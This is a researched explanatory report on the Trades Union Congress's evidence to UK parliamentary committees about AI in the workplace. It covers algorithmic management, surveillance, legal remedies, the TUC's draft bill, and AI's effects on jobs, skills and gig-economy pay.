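# The Trades Union Congress's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on AI

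## The TUC and the inquiries it gave evidence to

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the federation to which most British trade unions belong. Its member unions recruit workers and bargain with employers. The TUC does research for them and argues their common case to ministers and Parliament. *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, from March 2023, gives its size as more than 5.5 million working people in 48 unions. *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, from three years later, gives it as 5.3 million in 47. The TUC wrote both documents for UK parliamentary committees whose inquiries included the effects of AI on people at work.

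The TUC's first concern about AI was algorithmic management, the use of software, including AI, to recruit, direct, monitor, assess, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. The TUC described a process that starts with surveillance, in which devices and programs collect data on workers, such as their precise location or physical movements. An algorithm then processes the data and produces a decision about a worker or a prompt meant to change the worker's behaviour. Algorithmic management also covers software that few people would call intelligent, such as a fixed rule that gives the fastest couriers the best shifts. It excludes some uses and effects of AI at work, such as a clerk drafting letters with a chatbot or an employer cutting posts because a chatbot can do the job. The TUC addressed these at length in 2026.

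The TUC's project on AI used to manage workers ran for four years and produced most of the material the TUC later put before Parliament. Early in the project, the TUC asked workers about their experience. In 2021 the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters wrote a report for the TUC on how far existing law protected workers, and the TUC set out its demands in a manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*. It published guidance for union representatives in 2022. In 2023 it set up an AI taskforce to turn the demands into legislation, and in April 2024 it published the result, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. The bill is model legislation, so it has no force unless Parliament passes it. Allen and Masters drafted it, with advice from a committee that included unions, MPs of several parties, research institutes, the technology trade body techUK and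 the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. At the launch, the TUC said the policy in the bill was its own and not necessarily its advisers', so techUK's place on the committee does not show that the industry agreed with it.

In March 2023 the TUC based its arguments on the manifesto and the legal report, but by 2026 it had written its own provisions and could ask the government to enact them.

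### The policy the TUC was arguing against

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published its AI white paper, a policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), set out how the scheme would work. Ministers listed five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
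- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Each regulator would interpret the principles for its own sector, while a central team, at first inside government, would watch for risks and gaps. The principles had no statutory force. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them "when parliamentary time allows", but planned no immediate law on AI. They reasoned that regulation should fit the context, so it should apply to the use of AI rather than to the technology itself.

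The TUC's evidence to the human rights committee is dated 12 March, seventeen days before the white paper came out. That June, the TUC responded to the government's consultation on the white paper. It warned that the UK risked becoming "an international outlier", and pointed to Canada's compulsory impact assessments for algorithms and to the EU's AI Act, then in its last stage of negotiation (TUC, 2023). Computer Weekly also reported the TUC's complaint that many workers do not know when an employer uses AI to make decisions about them, in *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms*.

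### How an inquiry works

A select committee is a group of MPs, peers or both that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes recommendations. Most Commons committees shadow a government department. The Business and Trade Committee, which heard the TUC in July 2026, had become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee by the autumn because ministers had reorganised the departments. The Joint Committee on Human Rights draws its members from both Houses and covers all of government. The choice of committee matters to an organisation like the TUC because it determines how an issue is framed. For example, one committee treats software that tracks a warehouse worker as a problem of regulation, while another treats it as a problem of privacy.

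A committee begins with a call for evidence, which is a set of questions with a deadline, sometimes with little time to reply. The Business and Trade Committee opened its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* on 10 March 2026 and set a deadline of 3 April. Anyone may reply, and the 103 entries on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's list for its AI governance inquiry include Google, Rolls-Royce, a freelance consultant and a group called Pupils 2 Parliament.

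A submission becomes written evidence when the committee accepts it and publishes it under a reference number. The TUC's number in that inquiry is GAI0060. The letters identify the inquiry, and the digits come from the system that processes submissions. The digits are not a ranking, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee notes that the sequence may have gaps.

Oral evidence is scarcer than written evidence. The committee chooses whom to invite, members question them in public, and clerks publish a transcript with numbered questions. By the summer of 2023, the AI governance inquiry had received more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. Witnesses usually sit in panels and have limited control over what they discuss. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the TUC's witness first spoke at Q155, when the chair asked for his view on a question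 that another member had put to the panel two questions earlier.

Members then agree a report. On 19 July 2023, eight members of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee met and agreed all 124 paragraphs of a draft by their chair, Greg Clark. The committee published it as an interim report on 31 August, and its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, followed on 28 May 2024. The government must respond to a committee's recommendations, normally within two months, but need not accept them.

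Readers can easily overestimate the significance of an appearance in this process. Publication means that the committee accepted the submission as evidence for its inquiry, as it may have done with over a hundred others. An invitation means more, since members wanted to question this organisation rather than the many others that had written in, but it does not mean that they believed the answers. A citation shows that the evidence was of some use in writing the report, often for a small point. In the 2023 interim report, for example, a single footnote cites three submissions, from the defence trade body ADS, the information company RELX and the security firm NCC Group, to support a remark that one forum of regulators was an example of good practice.

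The TUC wanted committees to recommend its proposals, and three terms describe how they responded. A committee has *cited* the TUC if its report refers to the TUC's evidence. It has *adopted* a proposal if it recommends what the TUC asked for and credits the TUC. It has *matched* a proposal if it recommends the same thing without the credit. A match is weak evidence of influence, because the TUC was seldom alone in asking. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the Institute for the Future of Work, all of which later advised on the TUC draft bill, sent their own submissions to the AI governance inquiry. A committee that recommended an idea these groups shared could have got it from any of them.

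### The record

Parliamentary records and the TUC's own publications confirm three written submissions on AI and one appearance before a committee.

| Date | Committee | Inquiry | Reference | Written or oral | TUC witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (inquiry launched 20 October 2022) | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Commons | Governance of artificial intelligence | GAI0060 | Written | – |
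| 12 March 2023 | Joint Committee on Human Rights, both Houses | Human rights at work | HRW0055 | Written | – |
| Spring 2026 (deadline 3 April) | Business and Trade Committee, Commons | Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce | AIB series | Written | – |
| 8 July 2026 | Business and Trade Committee, Commons | Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce | HC 125, Q151–171 | Oral | Adam Cantwell-Corn |

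The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the TUC's submission but had not called the TUC as a witness by the time of its interim report. The only union official among its 24 witnesses was Paul Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, who appeared in May 2023. The other witnesses that day came from the music industry and intellectual property law. No witness had yet spoken for workers in warehouses, call centres or delivery vans, where much algorithmic management takes place.

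The TUC's 2026 written evidence is less clearly documented. Submissions to that inquiry carry numbers beginning AIB. For example, Ozturkcan and Toral's submission, in *Epistemic Dispossession and Worker Agency*, is AIB0018. The TUC published its text on its website on 22 July 2026, without a parliamentary number. The text cites research from March 2026, so the TUC must have finished it in the few weeks before the deadline.

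Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's lead on AI and technology policy, gave evidence on the day the chair, Liam Byrne, said the committee was wrapping up the inquiry. He shared the panel with the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, and Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs the London AI and Jobs Taskforce. The timing probably helped him, because three ministers, including those for employment rights and for AI, were due before the committee later that afternoon, and members could put to them what they had just heard. The committee had heard from unions once before in the inquiry, on 16 June, when Kate Jones spoke for the public service union UNISON.

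The TUC gave no evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), lists everyone who gave written or oral evidence, and the TUC is not among them. Other organisations with an interest in work did give evidence, namely the National Union of Journalists (LLM0007), the Writers' Guild of Great Britain (LLM0016) and, for employers, the Confederation of British Industry (LLM0069). Why the TUC did not take part is not on record, but the scope of the call for evidence may be part of the reason. The call ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Its six questions covered the models' capabilities, the white paper, the regulators and other countries' rules, and none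 asked about employment. The report still discusses workers, but any similarity between its conclusions and the TUC's views cannot come from a TUC submission to the inquiry.

It is unclear whether the TUC submitted written evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its second inquiry in this field. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral sessions. Nobody from the TUC gave evidence on AI in the sessions of January and February 2026, when the witnesses on the subject were technology companies, specialists, regulators and the minister. The TUC may also have written to earlier inquiries that touched on AI, including the Lords inquiry on AI in 2017–18, the Commons inquiry on automation in 2018–19, and those on the post-pandemic labour market and connected technology in 2022–23.

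Some of the TUC's appearances at Westminster were outside the select committee system. Recruiter, in *More consultation needed with workers on introducing AI in workplace* (2025), reported that Mary Towers, a TUC policy officer, spoke on 21 January 2025 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Modernising Employment, which was looking at digital hiring. All-party groups are informal associations of MPs and peers that can hold meetings and publish reports much as a committee does, but the government has no obligation to reply to them.

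## The case for new law on AI used to manage workers

The TUC accepted that workers had some legal protection from software. In their 2021 legal report, Allen and Masters thought that discrimination law could in principle deal with a biased algorithm and that human rights law adequately protected privacy. But they worried that workers could not use these rights without knowing what the software had done, and often could not tell which company was responsible.

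The TUC set out the argument in detail in two documents from 2023. Its *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress* (HRW0055) concentrates on surveillance, while its much longer *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, from June, covers the remedies. Both draw on the manifesto and legal report, which already existed when the TUC wrote GAI0060 for the Commons inquiry on AI governance. The June response is therefore a good guide to the TUC's position in that inquiry, but it answers questions that ministers asked in the white paper, so it is not a good guide to the wording of GAI0060.

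### Surveillance and who reports it

HRW0055 starts with how much information employers can now collect about workers. Employers once relied on supervisors watching staff, and later on cameras. Now they can use location trackers, software that logs laptop activity, and tools that try to detect emotion or analyse sleep. The TUC argued that monitoring could continue at home because many of these devices are portable.

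The TUC supported this with polling. Britain Thinks, a research company, surveyed 2,209 workers in England and Wales online in December 2021, and 60 per cent reported some monitoring, up from 53 per cent in 2020. In separate TUC research, 27 per cent said their employer screened their communications, 13 per cent had experienced desktop monitoring and 8 per cent knew of social media screening. The 2021 poll also found differences between groups:

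| Workers reporting | White | Black, Asian and minority ethnic | No disability | Severe or moderate disability | Severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of all their activities | 19% | 33% | 21% | 24% | 39% |
| Facial recognition used to monitor mood | 1% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Devices tracking their location at work | 4% | 8% | – | – | – |

The ethnic gap is wide on all three measures. The disability gap is mostly among people with severe disabilities, since the middle group answered much as non-disabled workers did. HRW0055 does not give the size of the groups, and 7 per cent of a small group may be only a few people. The figures also do not separate ethnicity from occupation, so some of the ethnic gap may come from the kinds of jobs people do. A bigger limitation for the legal argument is that the poll measured monitoring, but not how often software used the data to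 make decisions about people's jobs.

### Why existing rights are hard to use

Under the Equality Act 2010, a worker claiming discrimination must first show facts from which a tribunal could infer it, and only then does the employer have to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts might be a remark or a pattern of promotions when the manager is human, but with a scoring system they are in data about people the worker has never met, or in a model that the employer may not understand either. In HRW0055, the TUC quoted Allen and Masters' conclusion that workers can use the law effectively only "where transparency is guaranteed".

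Responsibility is also hard to assign. Bias can enter when a developer trains a model on past applicants, when a supplier adapts it, or when the employer chooses the pass mark. The worker will normally sue the employer, which may never have seen the training data, while the developer has no employment relationship with the worker. In June the TUC added that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build into their products, lengthen the chain of companies involved and make liability harder to assign. It called the white paper's plan to regulate this chain through principles "wholly inadequate", because the plan avoided the question of who was legally accountable.

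The TUC saw two weaknesses in the data protection law that ought to help with this secrecy. In 2023, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, restricted significant decisions made entirely by machine, with an exception for decisions necessary to a contract. The TUC expected employers to "routinely argue" that the exception covered them. It also doubted that anyone would enforce the law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had decided 84 matters in a year, compared with 11,155 employment tribunal judgments in England and Wales. The comparison is crude because the two bodies do different jobs and tribunals hear every kind of employment dispute, but it helps explain why the TUC wanted workers to have a right over inaccurate data that they could enforce in a tribunal.

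Dismissal law has a different weakness. A tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably on what it believed at the time, so an employer that sacks someone over a false productivity figure may have a defence if it had good grounds to trust the figure. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, which excludes many couriers and drivers, and they cannot claim it over a written warning. Contract law offers some further protection. *The next big frontier for employment law* (2021), law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the legal report, cites the employer's duty of trust and confidence and employees' right to challenge irrational or perverse decisions.

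Allen and Masters were fairly content with the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They objected that employers had no binding guidance on when monitoring infringes it, or on how to weigh a worker's privacy against a business need. They also found no UK law that let workers enforce limits on work messages in their private time.

### What the TUC asked for

The June 2023 response contains more than a dozen proposals. These are the main ones for individual decisions:

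| Remedy | What the TUC wanted |
|---|---|
| Consultation | A statutory duty to consult unions about high-risk systems, including those an employer uses through a third party |
| Explanation | A right to a personalised explanation, and a register of high-risk systems open to staff and job applicants |
| Human review | A right to have a person review any high-risk decision, and to meet a person when the employer makes it |
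| Impact assessment | Compulsory equality audits as part of data protection impact assessments, which employers would publish |
| Access to data | A right for workers to collect and combine workplace data, and for unions to represent them in data protection matters |
| Liability for discrimination | Liability for everyone in the chain who had not taken reasonable steps, with the burden of proof reversed |
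| Inaccurate data | A right, enforceable in a tribunal, not to suffer dismissal or other harm because of wrong data |

Taylor Wessing described the liability proposal in the legal report as joint and several, meaning a worker could recover the whole award from any one of the companies involved. The TUC wanted protection for job applicants and the self-employed as well as employees. It also asked for a right to disconnect from work, and for trade agreements that do not let intellectual property rights block transparency for workers.

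Consulting workers was central to the manifesto. The TUC raised this again in September 2026 in *Make Work Pay*, its reply to a government consultation on monitoring, and cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect. More than 70 per cent had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey measured trust among one union's members and does not show how many employers consult their workers.

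Most of these duties apply only to high-risk decisions, which are those with serious consequences for a worker, such as hiring or dismissal. The TUC wanted the definition to be as broad as possible without catching harmless uses, and left the detail to guidance for each sector. That detail is important because software that arranges shifts may be a convenience in an office with fixed salaries but can determine a courier's income for the week.

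The law firm Linklaters agreed in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* that the UK lacked targeted protection against unfair or biased algorithmic decisions, and thought the TUC's draft bill could prove influential. In its 2026 written evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC asked the government to enact the bill's provisions, particularly those on workplace AI impact assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and stronger data rights.

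### A rejected applicant

The TUC's legal report, *Technology Managing People* (2021), includes a case study on scoring job applicants from biometric data. A simpler, invented case shows what the proposals would change. A call centre buys software to score recorded interviews and rejects every applicant who scores below 60. One applicant, whose stammer counts as a disability, scores 52.

Under existing law she has a right to know how the employer uses her data and to ask for a copy, which may include her score but will not include other applicants' scores. In 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which let someone facing a significant decision made solely by software obtain information about it, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), the consultation on workplace monitoring, explains that token oversight does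 not count as human involvement. But if a recruiter listened to the recording and genuinely chose to follow the score, the applicant probably loses these safeguards.

She can still claim disability discrimination, but she needs some evidence that the software marks down people who stammer, and if anyone has this evidence it is probably the supplier. If she has enough to shift the burden of proof, which she may not, the employer cannot win just by saying that it does not understand its own software. She cannot claim unfair dismissal because she never had the job.

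Under the TUC's proposals, she would learn about the software from the register before she applied. She could ask why she scored 52 and have a person review the rejection, even if a recruiter took part in the original decision. The published equality audit might show that nobody had tested the software on people who stammer. In a tribunal, the employer would start with the burden of proof, and the supplier would also be liable unless it had taken reasonable steps. She could still lose, since the reviewer might agree with the score, and she may learn little from even an accurate explanation of a complicated model.

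The proposed right over inaccurate data would matter more to someone already in work. If a scanner wrongly records a warehouse worker as idle for an hour and he gets a final warning, he can ask the employer to correct the record, but he cannot claim unfair dismissal because he has not been dismissed. The TUC's proposal would let him challenge the warning at a tribunal.

### The argument about undercutting

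In its 2026 evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC repeats its argument that opaque software can entrench bias and make it harder to contest. It adds that constant surveillance and a faster pace of work threaten workers' health, and that employers could use data to identify people likely to organise a union. Monitoring and content moderation tools might also restrict how those people communicate, which the TUC thinks could interfere with freedom of association under Article 11 of the Convention. These passages cite no study or case, although most of the submission is heavily referenced.

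Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's witness, gave the Business and Trade Committee an economic argument that the 2023 documents lack. At Q165 Justin Madders, an MP who had taken part in the TUC's working group on the bill, asked whether current regulation could deal with software that filters applicants, assigns tasks, sets pay and helps choose people for redundancy. Cantwell-Corn said it could not. He argued that a logistics company that declines to squeeze its staff gets undercut by one that does, and that technology makes the squeezing easier, so good management culture needs to be backed by minimum legal standards.

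The argument about undercutting works only if harsh monitoring saves money. The UK government associates excessive monitoring with lower motivation, higher staff turnover and more conflict, and Cantwell-Corn told MPs that the best uses of AI are in organisations with fair and effective management. If good management saved money everywhere, good employers would undercut harsh ones. Both claims can hold if the cost of bad management depends on the job. A software company that drives away its experienced engineers pays heavily, but a warehouse that can replace a picker in a week may not. That seems plausible, and it would make the case for a legal minimum strongest where workers are easiest to replace. Cantwell-Corn gave no figures on this.

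He also described a newer practice in which employers ask logistics and factory workers to wear forward-facing cameras that collect training data for robots. Carl-Benedikt Frey, on the same panel, expected that firms would gain a great deal from capturing the knowledge that workers carry in their heads, and that this would conflict with privacy.

### The case for relying on existing law

A defender of existing law can draw much of the argument from the TUC's own documents. Allen and Masters thought equality law capable and Article 8 adequate, and the June 2023 response lists further "helpful rights" in contract, unfair dismissal, data protection and health and safety law. If the only problem is that employers and workers do not understand these rights, guidance would be quicker than a new Act. The government lends this view some support in its 2026 consultation, where it accepts that employers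 may not always understand the relevant law or apply it consistently. Since 2023, Articles 22A to 22D have also come into force, and the ICO has published guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Another set of duties covering the same decision might confuse employers further.

The white paper also argued that regulation should fit the context. Software that allocates hospital shifts and software that ranks job applicants carry different risks, and regulators who know the setting should judge those risks better than legislators writing a general statute could. The TUC called this approach "sensible" but replied that the white paper made no specific provision for the workplace, where the main regulators, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, each cover the whole economy. Our rejected applicant might have grounds to complain to both. The TUC recalled that whistleblowers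 have struggled to establish which regulator should handle a complaint, and predicted that under-resourced regulators would not make principles without statutory force effective. I find this the most convincing part of its response, because the argument from sector expertise is weakest where no single regulator is responsible for the sector.

The TUC's 2023 documents answer the objection about cost least well. Baroness Lane-Fox, who had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce, told the Business and Trade Committee that the government should first make better use of existing regulations. She imagined a small business begging not to be given more to do. She had earlier recalled that 84 per cent of smaller firms once told the Chambers they did not know what to do about AI, and said the figure had since fallen to 64 per cent or perhaps nearer 50. Such firms are unlikely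 to employ anyone who can audit a hiring tool. Many suppliers are small too. Katherine Holden of techUK told the UK Parliament that about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 members were small or medium-sized.

The June 2023 response proposes no lighter duties for small employers. Sharing liability along the supply chain might still help them, because the developer would bear part of the cost of a claim and one good audit by a supplier could serve hundreds of customers.

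None of the three ministers who appeared before the Business and Trade Committee later that afternoon said that existing workplace law was enough. Kate Dearden, the minister for employment rights, wanted rights to keep pace with technology. When Madders asked whether she planned to legislate on algorithmic decisions and unequal bargaining power, she said the government would first gather evidence through its monitoring consultation, which had opened that day with options ranging from statutory guidance to regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, questioned the need for a statute on government testing of the most advanced AI models before release, arguing that voluntary access to those models already worked. That argument has little bearing on AI used to manage workers.

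### Transparency and the missing evidence

The two sides are closest on transparency. At Q166 Madders asked the panel whether it was an absolute baseline. Cantwell-Corn called it a minimum, Lane-Fox called it "entry level", and Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work agreed. The white paper's principles also include transparency.

The TUC, Lane-Fox and Thomas may not all want employers to tell people the same things about AI. An employer can add a sentence to a job advert saying that software will score applicants. It needs the supplier's help to explain how the scoring works, and it may need a different product to explain why one person got a particular score. The TUC wants employers to do all three. Lane-Fox wanted people who send in a CV to understand how the employer uses it and where the data goes, which is more than a notice but may be less than an explanation of each person's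 score. Thomas suggested a law based on principles, with more information sharing and consultation, that would develop over time alongside guidance from regulators.

Better evidence would help with the rest of the dispute. According to the UK government, estimates of the prevalence of workplace monitoring range from 20 to 85 per cent, probably in part because researchers define it differently. Even an exact figure would not show how often a score decides who gets hired or dismissed. It would also help to know what an impact assessment would cost a small employer when the supplier does most of the assessment. Testing the undercutting argument would require comparing costs and staff turnover in heavily monitored warehouses with those in others. If the ICO's guidance changes what employers do over the next year or two, the case for a new Act will be weaker.

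The TUC's central legal claim is the hardest to test. Neither HRW0055 nor the June response gives the obvious measure, the number of discrimination claims that fail because the worker could not find out how a system worked. Any such count would be too low, because people who cannot find out how software scored them seldom reach a tribunal.

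## The 2026 evidence on jobs, pay and bargaining

The TUC's 2023 evidence was mainly about software that manages people. Its 2026 written evidence to the Business and Trade Committee also covered AI's effect on the number of jobs, on pay and on who keeps the profit. The TUC argued that AI use is "broad but shallow", with many people using the tools but little productivity gain so far. It blamed this largely on employers leaving workers out of decisions about technology, although workers know the job and can spot a tool's mistakes. It also argued that without collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for a group of workers, the gains will go to owners.

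The claim about bargaining needs its own evidence, because a company can involve its staff closely, become more productive and keep all the money.

### Productivity so far

To support its claim that AI use is shallow, the TUC cited a study by the consultancy BCG. Many organisations count log-ins to AI tools, but BCG found that heavier use was only weakly related to the quality or productivity of work and sometimes coincided with a decline. At the Business and Trade Committee's hearing in July 2026, the TUC's witness, Adam Cantwell-Corn, called counting log-ins "adoption theatre" (Q159). Carl-Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist on the panel, also thought the emphasis on adoption was premature, saying that if everyone uses AI for emails, the result will be more emails.

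Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses told the Business and Trade Committee in June that up to 55 per cent of small firms knowingly used AI, with average gains of 11 per cent in productivity and 3 per cent in revenue. He did not explain how the firms measured these gains. But Dave Sellick, an accountant who works with around 50 small businesses, had seen no measurable return yet.

The TUC also cited out-of-date evidence from a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Between February and June 2025, experienced software developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

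METR (2026) published an update on 24 February, more than a month before the committee's deadline. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, ten developers from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thought both were probably underestimates, because some developers refused to take part and 30 to 50 per cent held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much.

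In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR doubted that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff, who probably remembered how much developers had overestimated AI's help before, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work. The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. In July, Cantwell-Corn told MPs that experienced programmers were more productive with coding assistants and were earning more as a result (Q168).

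### Which jobs are at risk

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a job by counting how many of its tasks AI could do. The TUC argued that this count, called exposure, does not predict job losses on its own. Drawing on 2026 work by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, it told the committee that job losses depend on task complementarity, elasticity of demand and the number of core tasks in the job.

Task complementarity means that automating one task can make a worker's other tasks more valuable. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that when AI writes code cheaply, there is far more code to check. Engineers who can check it therefore become more useful, but those who only write code do not.

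Elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI halves the time a research report takes, and competition halves the price. The trade then needs a quarter more researchers if customers buy two and a half times as many reports, but a quarter fewer if they buy one and a half times as many.

Jobs with few core tasks are easier to automate. A lorry driver mostly drives, so a self-driving lorry would do most of the job. A management consultant's work includes looking after clients and making judgements about strategy, which AI may do less well.

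The main British study the TUC cites is hard to reconcile with this last factor. Klein Teeselink scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the usual time, and scored each firm by averaging across its workforce. He then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Vickers reported in PoliticsHome in 2025 that the data came from millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles. According to the TUC, total employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5 per cent and junior posts by 5.8 per cent. But the effects were mostly in high-wage industries and occupations, where jobs tend to have many core tasks. In low-wage industries, exposure made little difference. One possible explanation is that junior professionals do a narrower range of tasks than their seniors. Another is that low-wage work often includes physical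 tasks, such as driving lorries, that chatbots cannot do.

The percentages measure a gap that opened between more and less exposed firms, so an exposed firm may still have grown. The TUC added that average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300, and gave this as an example of AI raising wages. But average pay also rises when a firm hires fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. Klein Teeselink told Singh that salaries had fallen in the more exposed firms and occupations, though he may have meant salaries in job adverts. He did not think his study settled whether AI was replacing workers or helping them, since firms may have stopped hiring because they did not know how many people they would need.

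Other research partly supports the finding on juniors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on overall employment, but also American data showing declines for younger workers in exposed jobs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a November paper on firms that adopted AI coding tools, found that demand shifted from entry-level to experienced workers, but found no clear change in hiring for other junior technical roles. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet in which junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from a peak in spring 2022. The fall began months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can hardly have started it.

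Frey told MPs that AI had not yet had much effect on the labour market outside pockets such as translation and coding (Q151). He thought most work still needed people to check AI's output. But he expected larger effects later, for instance if AI makes accounting easy enough for firms to hire in Manila rather than the City of London. Cantwell-Corn did not claim that mass job losses had begun either, and spoke of "radical uncertainty".

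### Skills and bargaining power

The TUC is interested in skills partly because they affect pay. Workers sell their time and skill, so if AI leaves them less skilled, they have less to bargain with. At Q168 Cantwell-Corn cited a 2026 study in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave two groups of programmers a task. The group with AI showed 17 per cent lower mastery of the skill and, according to the TUC's written evidence, was no more productive.

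Cantwell-Corn described these programmers as "deskilled", which overstates what the comparison shows. Their lower scores after the task probably mean that they learned less from it, but they may not have lost any skill they already had. The TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) cited a better example of lost skill, a medical study in which AI improved the accuracy of colonoscopies but clinicians who used it routinely did worse once it was removed.

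Two later studies suggest that the harm depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI available and then without it. Those who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams, who may have used AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. If so, employers could organise training in ways that protect skills, and unions could bargain over how they do it.

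### Pay set by algorithm

The TUC's most detailed evidence on pay was about Uber drivers. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from the company. In 2023 Uber replaced a fixed commission with dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay before costs such as fuel fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after.

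Those figures include the time drivers spend waiting for a job. On Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, pay fell by about 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91, rather than by 14 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits.

The TUC told the committee that Uber's commission had risen from roughly 25 to 29 per cent. The median commission did rise by that much, but the mean stayed at 25 per cent. Uber could still earn more because it took a higher commission on expensive trips. For example, if it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £30 fare, its average commission per trip is 25 per cent, but it keeps £13 of the £40, or about a third.

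The TUC also wrote that the new system had reduced drivers' earnings. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) makes the same causal claim, but Binns and colleagues state that their design cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. If Uber recruited heavily that year, drivers might have waited longer under the old system too. The drivers studied were also volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and may have been more likely than others to have had trouble with Uber. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber did not recognise the figures and pointed out that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. It also reports that the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, run by a former Uber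 driver, commissioned the study.

At Q167 Cantwell-Corn said that algorithmic pay-setting in the gig economy, where platforms may offer different workers different rates for the same job, "should be banned". The written evidence had criticised the practice, but its recommendations did not include a ban. He argued that people cannot bargain over pay they cannot see. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a TUC report based on 11 workers' accounts, adds that a union has no wage rate to negotiate when an algorithm prices each job. The report asks the government to end dynamic pay-setting, reform employment status and give workers collective rights to data.

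The study of Uber makes a good case for transparency. Drivers now get a weekly summary of Uber's share, but this does not show how the company divided each fare. The case for banning dynamic pay is weaker, partly because the TUC defines it to include any variable pay that an algorithm sets for a task. That could cover higher night rates that draw drivers to busy areas, which some drivers may welcome. A narrower ban on paying different people different amounts for the same job would avoid this problem. Frey had no strong view on the question.

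### Who gets the gains

Because AI's effects are uncertain, Cantwell-Corn proposed a "no-regrets" approach, meaning policies worth having whatever AI turns out to do (Q155). He pointed to low spending on skills and investment, and said British business was the worst on both in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The TUC's 2025 strategy is more cautious, putting private investment lowest in the G7 and employers' training spending per head at half the EU average.

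He then gave British Gas as an example of what happens to the gains. About 500 call centre workers were due to lose their jobs as customers turned to chatbots. The remaining staff got the angriest customers and the hardest problems, and when they asked for higher pay to match, the company refused to discuss it. Shareholder dividends rose by 33 per cent in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2025. Cantwell-Corn accepted that much of this came from energy prices, so the dividends are weak evidence of the profits from chatbots. The company's refusal to negotiate when the work became harder is the more useful part of the example.

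Driverless cars raise a similar problem. Cantwell-Corn said at Q158 that drivers' takings had dropped by around 10 per cent in American cities such as Phoenix, and that he knew of no substantial plan for London's 100,000 private hire drivers. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work agreed that the government was not ready.

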